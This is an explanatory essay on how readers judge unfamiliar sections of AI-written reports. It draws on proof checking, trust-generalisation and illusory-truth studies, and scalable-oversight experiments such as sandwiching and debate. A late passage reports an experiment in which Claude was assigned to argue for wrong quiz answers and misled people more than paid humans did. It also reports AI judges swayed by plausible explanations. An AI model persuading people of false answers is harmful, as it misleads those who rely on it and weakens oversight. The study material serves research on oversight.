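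A probabilistically checkable proof is a proof rewritten so that any flaw affects a fixed share of the text. The PCP theorem shows that every formal proof can be rewritten this way. A program can do the rewriting, which requires no knowledge of mathematics, and the new proof isn't much longer than the old one. The reviewer then reads a fixed number of randomly chosen bits (zeros and ones), however long the proof is.

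A correct proof always passes this check. According to Chazelle (2001), in *The PCP theorem*, a reviewer who reads only three bits of a wrong proof will accept it slightly more than half the time. If the reviewer reads as many bits as it takes to store two lines of Chazelle's article, the probability of accepting the wrong proof falls to $10^{-100}$.

The method relies on error-correcting codes, which spread information so widely that a small change shows up almost everywhere. In a simplified example, the author starts with ten numbers. Exactly one polynomial of degree nine or less takes those values at the points 1 to 10, and the author writes down its values at the points 1 to 1,000 instead. Two different polynomials of this kind can agree at no more than nine points, so changing one of the original numbers changes at least 991 of the 1,000 values. Comparing the two lists at one random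 point would reveal a difference at least 99% of the time.

A real reviewer has no correct list to compare with, so the full method adds random lookups to test whether the values are close to those of any such polynomial, and whether that polynomial satisfies the rules of the proof.

According to Chazelle, the remarkable part of probabilistically checkable proofs is that a correct proof becomes convincing, because an author trying to prove a false statement has no way to leave the errors out. If wrong proofs were instead marked by printing "2 + 2 = 3" on every other line, readers would spot them at once, but a dishonest author could leave those lines out, so a proof without them would convince nobody.

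Ordinary prose lacks this property because most of its claims don't constrain one another. If the reactor document is wrong about fuel supply, all 40 claims about the grid can still be true. If that one mistake made even 5% of the document's claims false, a random check of 80 claims would miss all the false ones less than 2% of the time. Because the mistake is confined to one claim, the check misses it 80% of the time.

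Prose does have some repetition, but an AI system can repeat a false figure consistently, so that the sections agree but are all wrong. Rewriting the document as a checkable proof isn't an option either, because the theorem applies only to formal proofs, whose steps follow from axioms by fixed rules, and no axioms determine whether a supplier will have enough fuel in 2035.

### Machine-checked proofs

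In 2026, mathematicians often avoided the sampling problem by having software check every step. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This usually takes a computer because there are so many steps. Lean is a language for writing such proofs, and a small program called its kernel checks them.

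On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture with consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Anthropic's Claude. It has about 17 million lines, so reading it at one line a second would take more than six months without a break. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that it was correct, on four grounds:

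- The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. It comes from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had carefully vetted it.
- The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people reported.
- The theorem that the code proves is exactly the statement in Mathlib, according to two independent comparison tools.
- Several independent proof checkers accept the proof.

The first of these depends on people understanding what a statement means, and software can do nearly all of the other three. Rubinstein also confirmed that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out an extra assumption hidden in its 175,187 files (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). One independent checker checked the whole proof in less than 28 minutes (Sutherland, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

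Proof checkers can have bugs, and people found a number of them in 2026 as AI models became good at spotting them. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that the Lean developers therefore recommend using several checkers, in the hope that they won't share a bug. A false proof would have to get past all of them, so the checkers are a case of independent support. Breitner also wrote one of the checkers used on the Riemann proof, and that checker comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

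All this happened before anyone understood the argument. On the day of its release, Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked this result as the least understood of three new ones.

The reader still has to make sure that the software checked the right statement. About 290 of OpenAI's 722 papers came with Lean code. The blogger estimates, in a passage from the Xena post quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), that the code for about 38 of them doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not said otherwise, but a reader who saw "comes with Lean code" and looked no further would have wrongly concluded that the software had checked the proof of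 the conjecture.

A valid Lean proof also doesn't show that the accompanying prose is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$ instead of $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. When asked to put this argument into Lean, ChatGPT produced a valid proof with the correct factors, which confirmed the theorem even though the original argument was wrong.

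Bastounis and colleagues found a subtler mismatch in OpenAI's proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down. One estimate in the paper is stronger than the corresponding estimate in the Lean code. They don't claim that the paper's version is false, and the theorem would stand even if it were, because the code proves it from the weaker version.

Machine checking has become much faster. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, recalls an old estimate that formalising one page of an undergraduate textbook takes 40 hours. OpenAI took 17 hours to verify its 166-page paper. Cook suggests using the same methods outside mathematics, for instance to prove that a set of security policies achieves its purpose under certain assumptions.

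The engineer could use them on parts of the reactor document. Software could prove that a price per unit of electricity follows from the stated construction cost, interest rate and output. It could even force the AI system to use "approval" in one sense throughout. But someone would still have to check whether the construction cost was right and whether the assumptions left out a cheaper alternative.

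## How people extend trust from one subject to another

The engineer has reasoned statistically so far, but few readers estimate variances before deciding whether to believe a section on nuclear fuel. To measure what people do instead, researchers in several experiments have shown participants an AI system's successes and failures on one task and asked what they expect from it on another.

### The human generalization function

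*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studies how people judge what a language model can do from the answers they have seen it give. For example, someone might see a model answer a chemistry question and then guess whether it can answer one about metabolism. The paper describes such guesses with a human generalization function, which takes one question and whether the model answered it correctly, and gives a person's belief that the model will get another question right.

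To measure how people generalise from one answer to another, researchers asked online participants how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly. They then showed how a model had answered a different question and let participants revise their estimates. The questions came from two standard tests of language models and covered 79 tasks, from law and literature to logic puzzles. In a pilot with randomly paired questions, most people left their estimates unchanged. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, and mostly used those pairs afterwards. Because of this selection, the nearly 19,000 examples they collected overstate how often people generalise between random questions.

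The wording of the two questions was the best guide to whether someone would change their mind. The researchers scored each prediction method by how often it ranked a pair of questions that had changed people's minds above one that hadn't, so guessing scores 0.5. A method that used only whether the model had got the earlier question right scored 0.60. Adding whether both questions came from the same task raised this to 0.69, and BERT, which read both questions, reached 0.81. The test favored BERT, however, because the researchers had picked the test pairs from the two extremes of its own earlier predictions. People also reacted more to errors than to successes. For random pairs, BERT estimated the chance of a change of mind at 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

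If people guess badly about a model's other abilities, a more capable model can perform worse in practice. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can only do arithmetic, and another that can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which students learn earlier. Someone who tries both may use the weaker model only for arithmetic, where it is always right. But they may trust the stronger model with all three kinds of problem and, if the three are equally common, get a wrong answer a third of the time.

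The researchers then compared eight real models, using BERT to simulate what people would believe after seeing one answer. GPT-4's abilities matched those beliefs best for a user who would rely on a model that seemed more than 50% likely to be right. For a user who required 99%, GPT-4 came last, but this ranking is weak evidence about the models because all eight scores fell between 0.379 and 0.392. The models are also long out of date, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with current ones.

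The mechanism could still apply to newer systems. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, describe frontier models as jagged, failing at some tasks that most people find simple. In a small side experiment, Vafa and colleagues found that people predicted other people's answers better than they predicted language models' answers. Rambachan, in MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people*, attributes this to language models lacking the patterns of expertise that people have.

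### Elementary and subtle mistakes

If a human author confused power with energy in the grid section, the engineer would reasonably doubt everything else that author wrote about electricity. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) tested whether people reason about AI in the same way. It used 414 school mathematics problems, of which ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% and the average person 67%. A problem's difficulty for people did not predict whether ChatGPT would solve it, but participants still expected ChatGPT to do worse on the problems people found harder. They also lost more confidence in it when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one.

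In another experiment, participants made 60 choices between a person and an AI, learning each time whether their choice had succeeded. The AI solved 66% of both the easy and the hard problems, while people solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones, so the best policy was to use the AI only for the hard problems. But 34% of participants ended up choosing the AI for both kinds when it had a name and seemed to type its answers, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a "black box". Some people had apparently inferred from the AI's success on hard problems that it was better at easy ones too.

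A more recent experiment found less evidence of this. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success.

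More errors led to lower bids, with averages of 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. The difficulty of the failed diagrams made no significant difference to bids, which averaged 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones. The study was designed to detect a difference of about five cents, so it could have missed a smaller effect. However, errors on easy diagrams lowered people's general expectations of AI, as measured by a questionnaire, more than errors on hard ones did. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely read or watched anything about AI also bid less after five errors if the errors had been on easy diagrams.

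The two papers may be compatible if elementary mistakes affect what people say about AI more than what they do with it, although Dreyfuss and Raux also found an effect on behaviour. They showed parents useless answers from a parenting chatbot, then offered them a choice between a link to the chatbot and a link to articles. 49% of parents chose the chatbot after answers that misunderstood the question in a way a person might, compared with 39% after stranger ones.

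The bids also suggest that people react too little to the number of errors. A 90% chance of winning 50 cents is worth 45 cents, and a 50% chance is worth 25. The tool was therefore worth 20 cents less to the group that saw five errors than to the group that saw one, but its bids were only six cents lower. Some of this gap makes sense, because success also depended on how well participants wrote their own instructions.

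### Carrying a belief from task to task

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, followed people's beliefs as they used one AI assistant for three tasks: judging whether sentences were grammatical, planning days of travel and answering questions about photographs. Each of 240 American adults did ten exercises per task. The researchers scripted the assistant's answers to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on photographs, and varied the order of the tasks.

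Before each task, participants estimated how likely the assistant was to get the next exercise right. For each exercise, they either answered themselves or let the assistant answer. They then saw the correct answer alongside the assistant's and gave a new estimate.

Participants partly carried their estimates over from one task to the next. If one person's estimate was 10 points higher than another's at the end of a task, that person's starting estimate for the next task was about 3 points higher in the main analysis and 4.3 points higher in a simpler one.

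Part of this may be temperament, since people who generally trusted automation started every task with higher estimates. The main analysis allows for such differences, but it may not remove them completely because each person changed tasks only twice. The random task order provides a cleaner test, because temperament couldn't affect which task came first. When the analysis left out people's final estimates, the assistant's actual accuracy in the previous task predicted the next starting estimate. People therefore seem to carry over some of what they have seen, though the effect may be smaller than 3 points.

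Within each task, participants changed their estimates in the right direction but too slowly. Biswas and colleagues compared them with Bayes' rule, which in this setting gives

$$\text{change in belief} = \frac{\text{outcome} - \text{current belief}}{n_0 + t}$$

The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and t is the number of answers seen so far, including this one. The term $n_0$ measures how firmly someone holds their starting belief, expressed as a number of past answers. The researchers worked it out by asking people in advance what they would believe after one right answer and after one wrong one.

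Suppose someone starts at 70% and holds that belief as firmly as if they had already seen nine answers. After a wrong answer, they should lower their estimate by 0.7/10, or 7 points. Participants moved only about 52% as far as the rule required, which here would be 3.6 points. Because the rule used their own predictions of how they would react, they fell short of their own standard. (Noise in those predictions could make the shortfall look larger than it was.)

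### How much carry-over is rational

Biswas and colleagues assume that a rational user would reset their beliefs completely at the start of a new task, so they count any carry-over as a departure from rationality. That is correct only if accuracy in one task says nothing about accuracy in the next. In general, if accuracy varies equally in the two subjects and has a correlation of r between them, the best starting belief is

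$$\text{average} + r \times (\text{belief after the first subject} - \text{average})$$

The rational share to carry over is the correlation, r. The prediction slope used earlier for sections was smaller because it also had to allow for luck in the observed error rate, whereas a well-formed belief already allows for that luck. If a participant thinks that AI assistants are right 65% of the time on average, and comes to believe that this one is right 85% of the time on photographs, carrying over 30% of the difference gives a starting belief of 71% for grammar. This is too high if the correlation is 0.1, which would justify only 67%, and too low if it is 0.8, which would justify 81%.

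Within the experiment, carrying trust over from one task to the next was a mistake, because each participant saw each accuracy level only once. Someone who knew the design should have expected lower accuracy after the 90% task, since the other two averaged 45%, and higher accuracy after the 30% task, since the other two averaged 75%. But participants could not have known this, and their reasoning should be judged by what they could have expected from an unfamiliar AI assistant.

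Like the prediction slope, the right correlation depends on how much the reader already knows about the system. Using the earlier standard deviations (12 points between the four deep research systems and 6 for section effects), the correlation between two sections of a report is 12²/(12² + 6²), or 0.8, if the reader doesn't know which of the four systems wrote it. If the reader knows the system and its documents vary by only 3 points, the correlation is 3²/(3² + 6²), or 0.2. Participants in the experiment knew nothing about their assistant, which is a reason to carry over a lot of trust, but grammar and photographs have less in common than two sections of a report, which is a reason to carry over less.

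Slow updating also reduces how much trust carries over. If people move only 52% as far as they should within one task and carry 30% to 43% of that change into the next, their starting belief in the next task shifts by only about 15% to 22% of what the evidence in the first warranted. By that measure, they carry over too little whenever the correlation is much above 0.2. For an engineer who knows the system well, the effects of slow updating and carryover might roughly cancel out.

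Crichton's complaint about newspaper readers was the opposite of Biswas and colleagues' complaint. He objected that readers with Gell-Mann amnesia carry over nothing from one subject to the next, which is the complete reset that Biswas and colleagues call rational. The legal maxim Crichton preferred amounts to carrying over everything. For a document written by one AI system, the right amount is somewhere in between.

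In the pilot by Vafa and colleagues, a single answer seldom changed anyone's opinion about an unrelated question. This need not be amnesia, because a single answer is weak evidence. After a right answer, the person who starts at 70% should raise their estimate by only 3 points in the same subject and, with a correlation of 0.3, by less than one point in another subject. After a wrong answer, they should lower it by 7 points in the same subject and about 2 in the other. Leaving the estimate alone is therefore often reasonable, and so is reacting more to errors than to right answers, at least for someone who expected the model to be right.

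Some evidence suggests that people expect an AI's abilities to be more uniform across subjects than they are. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), 203 people answered trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics, and estimated the scores of either another person or an AI system. The people and the AI systems had similar scores in each subject. Participants, even those who saw these scores after every round, expected an AI's abilities to be much more closely correlated across subjects than a person's. However, the researchers chose the AI models separately for each subject to match the human scores, so the experiment can't show how uneven a single real system would be.

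People may also blame one AI system for another's mistakes. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) found in 13 studies of government services that people generalised more broadly from AI failures than from human ones. Such generalising is harder to defend when the systems have different developers and data.

### From separate tasks to one document

All these experiments used short, separate tasks. None asked people to read a long argument and judge its unfamiliar sections. Trust could well carry over more strongly within one document. *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (2018) reports that people's trust in a robot carried over more readily between similar tasks. Two sections of a report share a layout and support the same conclusion, so they may seem more alike than a grammar exercise and a photograph.

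The participants were also mostly lay people recruited online. No experiment compared subjects in which someone was an expert with subjects in which they were a novice. An expert may learn more from an error, because they can tell a slip from a basic misunderstanding. But professional experience doesn't guarantee good judgment about where AI will fail. Gans cites a field experiment in which AI helped management consultants with some realistic tasks and made them worse at others that seemed similar.

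Self-confidence may matter too. Biswas and colleagues found that, among people with the same belief about the assistant's accuracy, those who were less sure of their own ability were more likely to let it answer. If readers behave the same way, the engineer will accept claims most readily in the sections they know least about, even if they don't expect those sections to be more accurate.

Participants in the experiments also had an easier task than someone judging a report, because they learned the correct answers. Someone who carried too much trust from photographs to grammar would soon see the assistant fail and could start correcting their estimate. The engineer gets no such feedback on the nuclear fuel section and may never correct a poor initial estimate of it.

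## How fluent prose affects belief in unfamiliar sections

The engineer may never find out which claims about nuclear fuel are true, but can see how well the section reads. If it is as clear and orderly as the grid section, it may seem just as reliable. Psychologists use the term "processing fluency" for how easy or difficult information is to take in. Schwarz (2018) argues that people use the feeling of ease or difficulty to judge whether something is true, even if it comes from something incidental, such as the way a text is printed.

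### Legible and rhyming statements

In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) varied how easy statements were to read without changing the words. They asked 229 undergraduates to judge whether 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" were true. Half the statements were about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. Some appeared on a white screen in highly visible blue or red, and others in less visible green, yellow or light blue. The students judged the less visible statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the highly visible ones somewhat more often.

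Unkelbach, Bayer and colleagues (2011) describe this study as the first test of whether fluency explains people's belief in statements they have met before. The effect was only 0.13 standard deviations, where psychologists usually call even 0.2 small, and it may not be real. In *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) ran two online studies in which people read high-contrast statements faster but did not judge them truer. When Aktepe and Heck pooled their results with earlier ones, the effect of colour looked less robust than psychologists had thought.

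Nearly all AI-written reports are black on white, so wording is more relevant than colour. A review, *Designing persuasive health materials using processing fluency*, lists an experiment by McGlone and Tofighbakhsh in which people judged rhyming aphorisms more accurate than versions that didn't rhyme. "Woes unite foes" seems truer than "woes unite enemies", although the two mean the same. But an aphorism is very different from a 40-claim section on uranium enrichment, so the effect may not apply there.

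### Repeated statements

The evidence on repetition is much stronger. In a typical experiment, people read a list of statements whose truth they are unlikely to know, then rate how true the statements in a second list are. The second list mixes some of the earlier statements with new ones, and people tend to rate the repeated statements as truer. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect, and the usual explanation is that a statement is easier to take in the second time.

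Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. They found signs that small studies with weak results were missing from the literature, and an earlier review had found that a suspiciously high 96% of studies reported significant effects. After correcting for the missing studies, Ye, Attali and colleagues estimated that repeating a statement raises its truth rating by 0.37 standard deviations. If ratings followed a bell curve, a repeated statement would be rated truer than a new one about 60% of the time.

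Fan and colleagues observed that deep research systems often reuse sources across sections. The engineer may find a construction cost more believable the third time she reads it in the reactor document, simply because it is familiar. The experiments don't show how large that effect would be, since most of them repeated trivia word for word within a single session.

Jalbert, Schwarz and Newman (2020), in *Only Half of What I'll Tell You is True*, found that repetition increased belief less among people who expected falsehoods. According to Ye and colleagues, asking people to rate a statement's accuracy when they first see it can also reduce the effect. Judging each claim when first reading it may therefore give a reader some protection, though it is unclear whether this works for claims the reader cannot judge.

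### Whether knowledge protects

In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015), Fazio and colleagues found that repeating a statement raised belief in it whether or not participants knew about the subject. Psychologists had long assumed that repetition affects only people who don't know the answer, so that nobody who knew the Pacific was the largest ocean would come to believe it was the Atlantic by reading that claim twice.

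They compared two models of how this might happen. In both, K is the probability that a person retrieves the relevant knowledge, F is the probability that they rely on fluency and so answer "true", and G is the probability that they guess "true" when they have nothing else to go on. In the first model, people search their memory and use fluency only if they find nothing. The chance that they accept a false claim is then

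$$(1-K)\,[F + (1-F)\,G]$$

In the second model, fluency comes first, and people search their memory only if they don't rely on it:

$$F + (1-F)(1-K)\,G$$

The two models make the same predictions for true claims. They differ only on false claims that the reader knows enough to reject, which are the claims the engineer has to catch in the familiar sections. Suppose G is 0.5, K is 0.6 in a familiar subject and 0 in an unfamiliar one, and repetition raises F from 0 to 0.2.

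| False claim in | Accepted when F is 0 | Accepted when F is 0.2, knowledge first | Accepted when F is 0.2, fluency first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A familiar subject | 20% | 24% | 36% |
| An unfamiliar subject | 50% | 60% | 60% |

The engineer's detection rate in the familiar subject falls from 80% to 76% if knowledge comes first, and to 64% if fluency does.

The data in Fazio and colleagues' second experiment fitted the fluency-first model but not the knowledge-first model. Two recent papers have tested the models again. In *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*, Schmidt and Heck (2026) ran three experiments and found cautious support for the fluency-first model, but they could not rule out a revised knowledge-first model in which people recognise true statements more easily than they reject false ones.

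*Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) reports that a similarly revised knowledge-first model did about as well as its rival when seven earlier data sets were reanalysed. In a new experiment with 198 people, repetition raised belief in plausible false statements by 0.25 standard deviations and in implausible ones by 0.17. The knowledge-first model fitted these results much better than its rival did. In a second experiment, participants saw a helpful hint before some statements, for example that helicopters need fuel and gliders don't. They judged those statements far more accurately, but repetition affected their judgments just as much as it did without the hints.

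The order of the two processes is still uncertain, but both sides found that repetition had some effect on claims people knew enough to judge. The errors that experts miss in AI reports, such as "all" in place of "most" or a swapped citation, resemble the plausible false statements much more than the implausible ones.

### Explanations that sound scientific

Experts had an advantage in an experiment on explanations. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg and colleagues (2008) gave people descriptions of psychological findings, each followed by a good or bad explanation. One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble setting their own knowledge aside, while the bad one just restated the finding. Some versions of each also mentioned brain scans and the frontal lobes, which added nothing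 to the logic.

Irrelevant neuroscience made explanations more satisfying to ordinary adults and students on a neuroscience course, especially when the explanations were bad, but it didn't have this effect on neuroscience experts. A similar split could occur within one reader. The engineer would probably notice if a paragraph on grid stability used technical terms to hide a circular argument, but might find a similar paragraph on neutron physics satisfying.

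The effect on non-experts has held up. In *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing*, Fernandez-Duque and colleagues (2015) found it again in experiments with college students. Adding pictures of brain scans made no further difference. In *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015) found that people also preferred longer explanations, and that length and neuroscience separately added to an explanation's appeal.

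Processing fluency probably does not explain this effect, because a sentence that mentions the frontal lobes is no easier to read than one that doesn't. The neuroscience may instead make readers feel that something has been explained. The participants also rated how satisfying the explanations were, which is not quite the same as believing them.

### The case for relying on fluency

Fluency may be a sensible guide to truth most of the time. *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* describes the standard account, in which people have learned from experience that fluent statements are more often true. The psychologist Christian Unkelbach tested this in *Reversing the Truth Effect*. In a training phase, he made fluent statements more likely to be false, and afterwards people judged fluent statements less true. In another experiment, he trained people with colour contrast,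 and the reversal carried over to statements that were fluent because people had seen them before.

A calculation shows why repetition would be a good cue to truth in ordinary life. Suppose 80% of the people who mention Osorno put it in Chile, and the other 20% are split evenly among four wrong countries, 5% each. Someone who thinks Chile and Peru equally likely then hears one person say Chile. A person is 16 times as likely to say this if Osorno is in Chile as if it is in Peru (80% against 5%), so the probability of Chile rises from 50% to 94%. A second, independent person saying Chile raises it to 99.6%. Repetition would be a good cue even if most people were wrong, as long as their errors were scattered enough that each wrong answer was rarer than the right one.

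The calculation assumes the mentions are independent. If the second person is only repeating the first, the probability stays at 94%. Similarly, when an AI-written document gives the same construction cost in three sections but all three figures come from one source, the repetition adds no evidence that the figure is correct. Goldman made the same point about disciples who repeat whatever their master says.

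Good style can be a reasonable cue too. A human author who writes clearly about reactor fuel has probably spent time on the subject, or had help from an editor who did. Goldman was wary of this evidence because smoothness can come from coaching, but most people don't make that effort for a subject they barely know. If polished text no longer takes effort to produce, the cue loses much of its value.

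### Polish, length and persuasion in AI text

Complex writing may already be a less reliable sign of quality in scientific papers. Kusumegi and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models*, analysed about two million preprints. Among papers with no sign of AI assistance, those with more complex writing were more likely to be published later in a journal. Among papers that seemed to have been written with AI help, the relationship reversed.

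This is evidence, with some reservations, that a traditional sign of quality has become unreliable. The researchers had to infer AI use from the text, and they used journal publication as a stand-in for quality. Complex writing also differs from fluent writing and may be harder to read, though both used to take skill and effort. Finally, the researchers compared papers with each other, so their results don't show whether style distinguishes good sections from bad ones within a single paper.

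Readers don't seem to have adjusted fully to AI text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) asked people how likely a model's answers were to be correct. People overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its usual explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the added length did not improve accuracy. When the researchers changed the explanations to express doubt where the model's internal confidence was lower, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

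A well-written explanation may also make people less inclined to look at the evidence. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, had 208 non-experts evaluate an AI system's verdicts on eight claims each. Participants saw the verdict, a certainty score and, in two of the three groups, a prose explanation. They could also click to open two evidence documents. Participants in every group said the evidence was the most useful information they had, but those with prose explanations used it less.

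Participants turned to the evidence when an explanation seemed inadequate or flawed. This only works if readers can recognise a flawed explanation, and in an unfamiliar section they often can't. The experiment also made checking unusually easy. In an earlier study that Warren and colleagues describe, where the evidence was behind ordinary links, people clicked at least one source only 22% to 28% of the time.

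The most direct comparison of AI and human persuasion is *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025). People took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Some chatted with a human persuader, who earned money for winning them over, and others with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. For each question, the researchers randomly told the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. The quiz takers knew only that their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

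| Persuader argues for | Quiz takers who chose that answer, with Claude | With a paid human |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| The wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% |

Claude was more persuasive than the human persuaders for both right and wrong answers, but its advantage was three times as large when it argued for the wrong answer. The gap between the two rows is about 50 percentage points for human persuaders and 43 for Claude, so people were somewhat worse at telling good advice from bad when it came from Claude.

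Fluency may have little to do with this. Claude's arguments may have been better in substance than the human persuaders', and Liu and colleagues' analysis of the messages suggests that Claude succeeded by expressing more conviction. Claude also became less persuasive over the course of the quiz, while the human persuaders did not. A static report cannot answer the reader's doubts, but it also gives the reader fewer chances to discover that it is unreliable.

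In a similar experiment, reported in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 14 AI models to decide whether answers to questions about images were correct. When a wrong answer came with a plausible explanation, the models rejected it 12.5 to 13.8 percentage points less often on average. Generic text in the form of an explanation did not have this effect, so the models were responding to specific support for the answer. This is not evidence about people, but it matters to a reader who plans to have another AI system judge the sections they can't, because that system may also be open to persuasion.

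### Even polish across sections

The reactor document's style is likely to be the same throughout. When human authors write outside their field, it often shows in vague phrases, misused terms or a paragraph that seems to be by someone else. An AI system can write about licensing law as confidently as it writes about transformers, whether or not it has the law right.

Suppose a human author's section is polished 90% of the time when the author knows the subject and 45% of the time when they don't. A reader who starts with even odds that the author knows the subject should raise the probability to 67% if the section is polished. If an AI system's sections are polished 99% of the time in either case, the probability should stay at 50%. A reader who judges the AI's text as if a human had written it will still raise the probability to 67% for each of the eight unfamiliar sections.

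A spot check might make readers more likely to trust fluent prose without good reason. The engineer reads two well-written sections, finds that their claims hold up, and may conclude that this kind of writing goes with accuracy. The other eight sections are written the same way, so the engineer may trust them too. But with no clumsy sections for comparison, the engineer can't tell whether polish and accuracy go together in this document.

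Finding no errors in two sections justifies slightly more trust in the other eight, as the earlier calculations showed. It would be a mistake to trust them even more because of their style if the style is the same whether the claims are true or false.

If a spot check finds no errors and leads the engineer to expect mostly true claims, the engineer might also begin to rely more on how familiar or easy a claim feels. This is a hypothesis, and the nearest evidence for it is an unexpected result from Schmidt and Heck's third experiment. They told some participants that three in four statements were true, and others that only one in four was. The first group guessed "true" more often, as expected. But under the fluency-first model, the estimated probability of relying on repetition was also higher in that group, at 0.26 compared with 0.08.

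Schmidt and Heck treat the result as a problem for their model because it is unclear why expectations should change how much people rely on fluency. The result makes them doubt that F measures fluency at all. Their participants also learned the proportion of true statements from the researchers, not by checking.

Unkelbach's training experiments also support the hypothesis, because they show that people can quickly learn what fluency means in a particular setting. The same learning could protect a reader who finds errors. After finding six false claims in two fluent sections, the engineer might distrust fluent writing, at least for the rest of the document.

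Each part of the hypothesis has some support, but no experiment seems to have tested them together in a long document. Researchers could do so by giving engineers a report whose grid section is either accurate or full of errors and whose fuel section is either polished or clumsy. Both versions of the fuel section would make the same claims at the same length. If the hypothesis is right, polish will raise belief in the fuel section more among engineers who found the grid section accurate than among those who found errors in it. If polish raises belief equally in both groups, style influences readers, but a spot check doesn't strengthen that influence.

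## Experiments with judges who cannot check everything

AI developers have a problem like the engineer's. They train models partly on people's judgments of the models' answers, and those judgments become less reliable as the answers go beyond what people can check. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people judge AI work that they could not judge unaided. Researchers test these methods on questions whose answers they know, so they can measure how often a judge who can't check everything still reaches the right verdict.

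### Sandwiching

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes an experimental design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra had proposed a year earlier. The model's ability lies between that of non-experts and that of experts. The non-experts use the model, without help from the experts, for a task they would do badly alone, and the experts then score the result. For example, people with no medical training might try to get sound medical advice from a model that has memorised both good research and nonsense, and doctors would then grade the advice. The engineer reading about nuclear fuel is in the non-experts' position, except that no expert will score the result.

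Bowman and colleagues ran a simpler version with answer keys instead of the experts. Participants chatted with an AI assistant to answer either specialised exam questions or questions about a 5,000-word story they had only five minutes to read.

| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 66% | 67% |
| People using the model | 75% | 77% |
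| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People using the model did better than people alone or the model alone. The samples were small, though, with four participants per task and 100 questions in each condition. The researchers also dropped one person from each task who did very well without the model.

Participants' confidence rose a little more than their accuracy. On the exam questions, their average confidence went from 54% without the model to 80% with it, and they went from slightly underconfident to slightly overconfident. When the group's combined answer to an exam question had the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time. Participants sometimes accepted false claims that the model stated confidently, because they knew too little to object. On the story questions, some participants asked the model for a quotation that contained the answer and then looked it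 up in the text.

### Debate and consultancy with short quotations

Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues proposed debate as an oversight method in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a less capable judge decides between them. The method relies on the assumption that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, tested this with people in every role, most of them experienced competitive debaters. The questions were about science fiction stories, so that judges couldn't already know the answers. A debate went as follows:

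1. The judge read a question and two possible answers, but not the story, and said how likely each answer was to be right.
2. Two debaters who had read the story wrote opening statements at the same time, each defending an assigned answer.
3. The judge commented, asked questions and gave new probabilities.
4. The debaters replied in turn. Each could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation. The judge's screen highlighted exact quotations, so the judge knew they were genuine.
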